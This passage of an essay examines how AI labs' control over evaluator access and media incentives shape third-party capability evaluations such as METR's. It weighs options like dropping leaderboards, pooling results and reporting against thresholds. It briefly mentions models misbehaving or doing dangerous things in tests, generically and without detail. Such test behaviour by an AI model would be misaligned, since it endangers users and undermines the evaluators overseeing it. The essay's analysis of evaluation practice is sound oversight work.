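Companies also control evaluators' access, deciding which models outsiders can test, when, and what they may publish. The ControlAI adviser said insiders had told him they would lose access if they criticised the companies. METR has been frank about these limits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes its statement that it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything" and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. Its co-founder Beth Barnes also said in an interview that METR had done some of this work under confidentiality agreements, without formal permission to warn anyone if it found something alarming.

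Dependence has not always kept METR quiet, since it publicly criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A company that allows such criticism may still benefit from a respected evaluator's review of its models, because many readers will remember that METR was involved and forget what it concluded.

Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, explained how these incentives shape which results people hear about. Journalists, founders and developers all like frightening discoveries about what a model can do, and developers can favour such results by choosing who gets access and what to feature in their system cards. Leicht wrote that a model that misbehaves 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves 50% of the time. Evaluators therefore gain little attention from measuring how likely a behaviour is.

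He also warned about a "rabbit-duck problem", named after the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. When a model does something dangerous in a test, worried readers see a new danger, while sceptics point out that the tester set the model up to do it. Both can keep their existing views. If the company then releases the model and nothing terrible happens, sceptics will have a reason to dismiss the next warning too.

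Leicht is persuasive about reputation, but he doesn't show that dramatic results speed developers up. He wrote when OpenAI's o1 was recent, and he offered no evidence that money or talent followed a particular evaluation. His account does suggest that more dramatic tests with no agreed response to them would make the problem worse.

### Publishing with less promotion

Evaluators can change how they publish without hiding that a danger exists. People have proposed at least seven ways to do it, and evaluators or developers already use versions of most of them.

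| Option | Who raised it | Use so far | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | Kwa | METR publishes no ranking | An easy answer to which model leads |
| No colours by company | Kwa | METR's original paper and website | A quick view of whether one company is pulling ahead |
| Private tasks | Kwa | METR keeps many tasks private | The chance to check the tasks |
| Only the best result across all models | A commenter on Christiano's 2023 essay | Christiano's team used a similar method | Knowledge of which company needs safeguards |
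| Typical scores beside upper bounds | Leicht, in a related form | METR gives both 50% and 80% horizons | A simple message |
| Results against a threshold | Leicht, in a related form | Developers' system cards | The trend over time |
| Delay | Kwa, who finds it unappealing | No regular use by METR | Up-to-date information |

The first two options take little effort, but they haven't stopped people from treating the chart as a contest. METR lists its results on a dedicated page that names models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so anyone can rank them, but the ranking would often be meaningless. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, for example, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Comparisons between models are a little more precise than single estimates, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but METR still cautions against reading much into close ones. METR could go further and report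 models with heavily overlapping intervals as tied, so that companies couldn't advertise a lead that may not exist.

Keeping tasks private protects the test's accuracy more than it reduces its promotional effect, because an investor can be impressed by a score without seeing the tasks. Kwa says accuracy was METR's main reason for using private tasks. The protection is incomplete because some of the tasks have public solutions, as Transformer's critic found. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find METR's weaknesses, several of which they found by studying the tasks it had published.

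Publishing only the best result on each task would make it harder for one company to boast. The commenter who suggested this feared that developers would otherwise compete to do best on a test of dangerous abilities. Christiano's team answered that it had published only the number of agents that completed each task, which has a similar effect. But pooling results can make AI as a whole look stronger than any single model. If three models each solve half of the tasks, and their successes are independent, they would be expected to solve 87.5% of the tasks between them. Models tend to solve the same tasks, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still exceed any one model's score. Pooling therefore stops a company from advertising its own score but gives the industry a more impressive one to advertise. Regulators also couldn't tell which company needs to act unless evaluators gave them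 the separate results in private.

Typical scores would correct the most common misreading, but only if evaluators make them as prominent as the upper bound. METR has published 80% horizons from the start, but journalists and investors still used the 50% trend and called it reliable. Under Leicht's version of this proposal, evaluators who find that a model can do something dangerous would also report how often it is likely to do it. Safety teams would still need the upper bound, because a behaviour that occurs in 1% of sessions hardly matters to a customer who runs one session but would occur about 10,000 times in a million sessions.

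Kwa also considered publishing less often, making a worse benchmark and seeking less publicity. None of these appealed to him under present conditions, though he thought that might change. He seems right about delay for released models. At the current doubling time, a three-month delay would leave the public with a time horizon estimate about 1.8 times too short, while developers would lose very little because they can test those models themselves. Delay makes more sense for unreleased models and new elicitation methods.

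A deliberately worse benchmark would probably not help either. METR's chart is as famous as ever, even though its tasks can no longer measure the best models precisely.

Stating results against a threshold is the most promising option, if it comes with a recommendation. Leicht wants evaluations to lead to advice, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, and to state clearly whether the concern is the current model or where the technology is heading. METR has come close to this in some assessments. For GPT-5.1, it concluded that if trends held, further development over the next six months would pose little risk of the kinds it had examined. That conclusion is much less useful to an advertiser than a rising curve, and readers can check it six months later.

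The public would lose some independence, because it would have to trust whoever chose the threshold. Thresholds for AI research are still vague, and Anthropic's estimate was so close to its threshold that a pass or fail alone would have hidden the most important fact, which was how close it was. Evaluators would therefore have to publish the margin and their uncertainty along with the verdict. They might also lose access to some companies if they advised against a release. But a company that released anyway would have to defend its decision in public, which it doesn't have to do when evaluators report only a high score.
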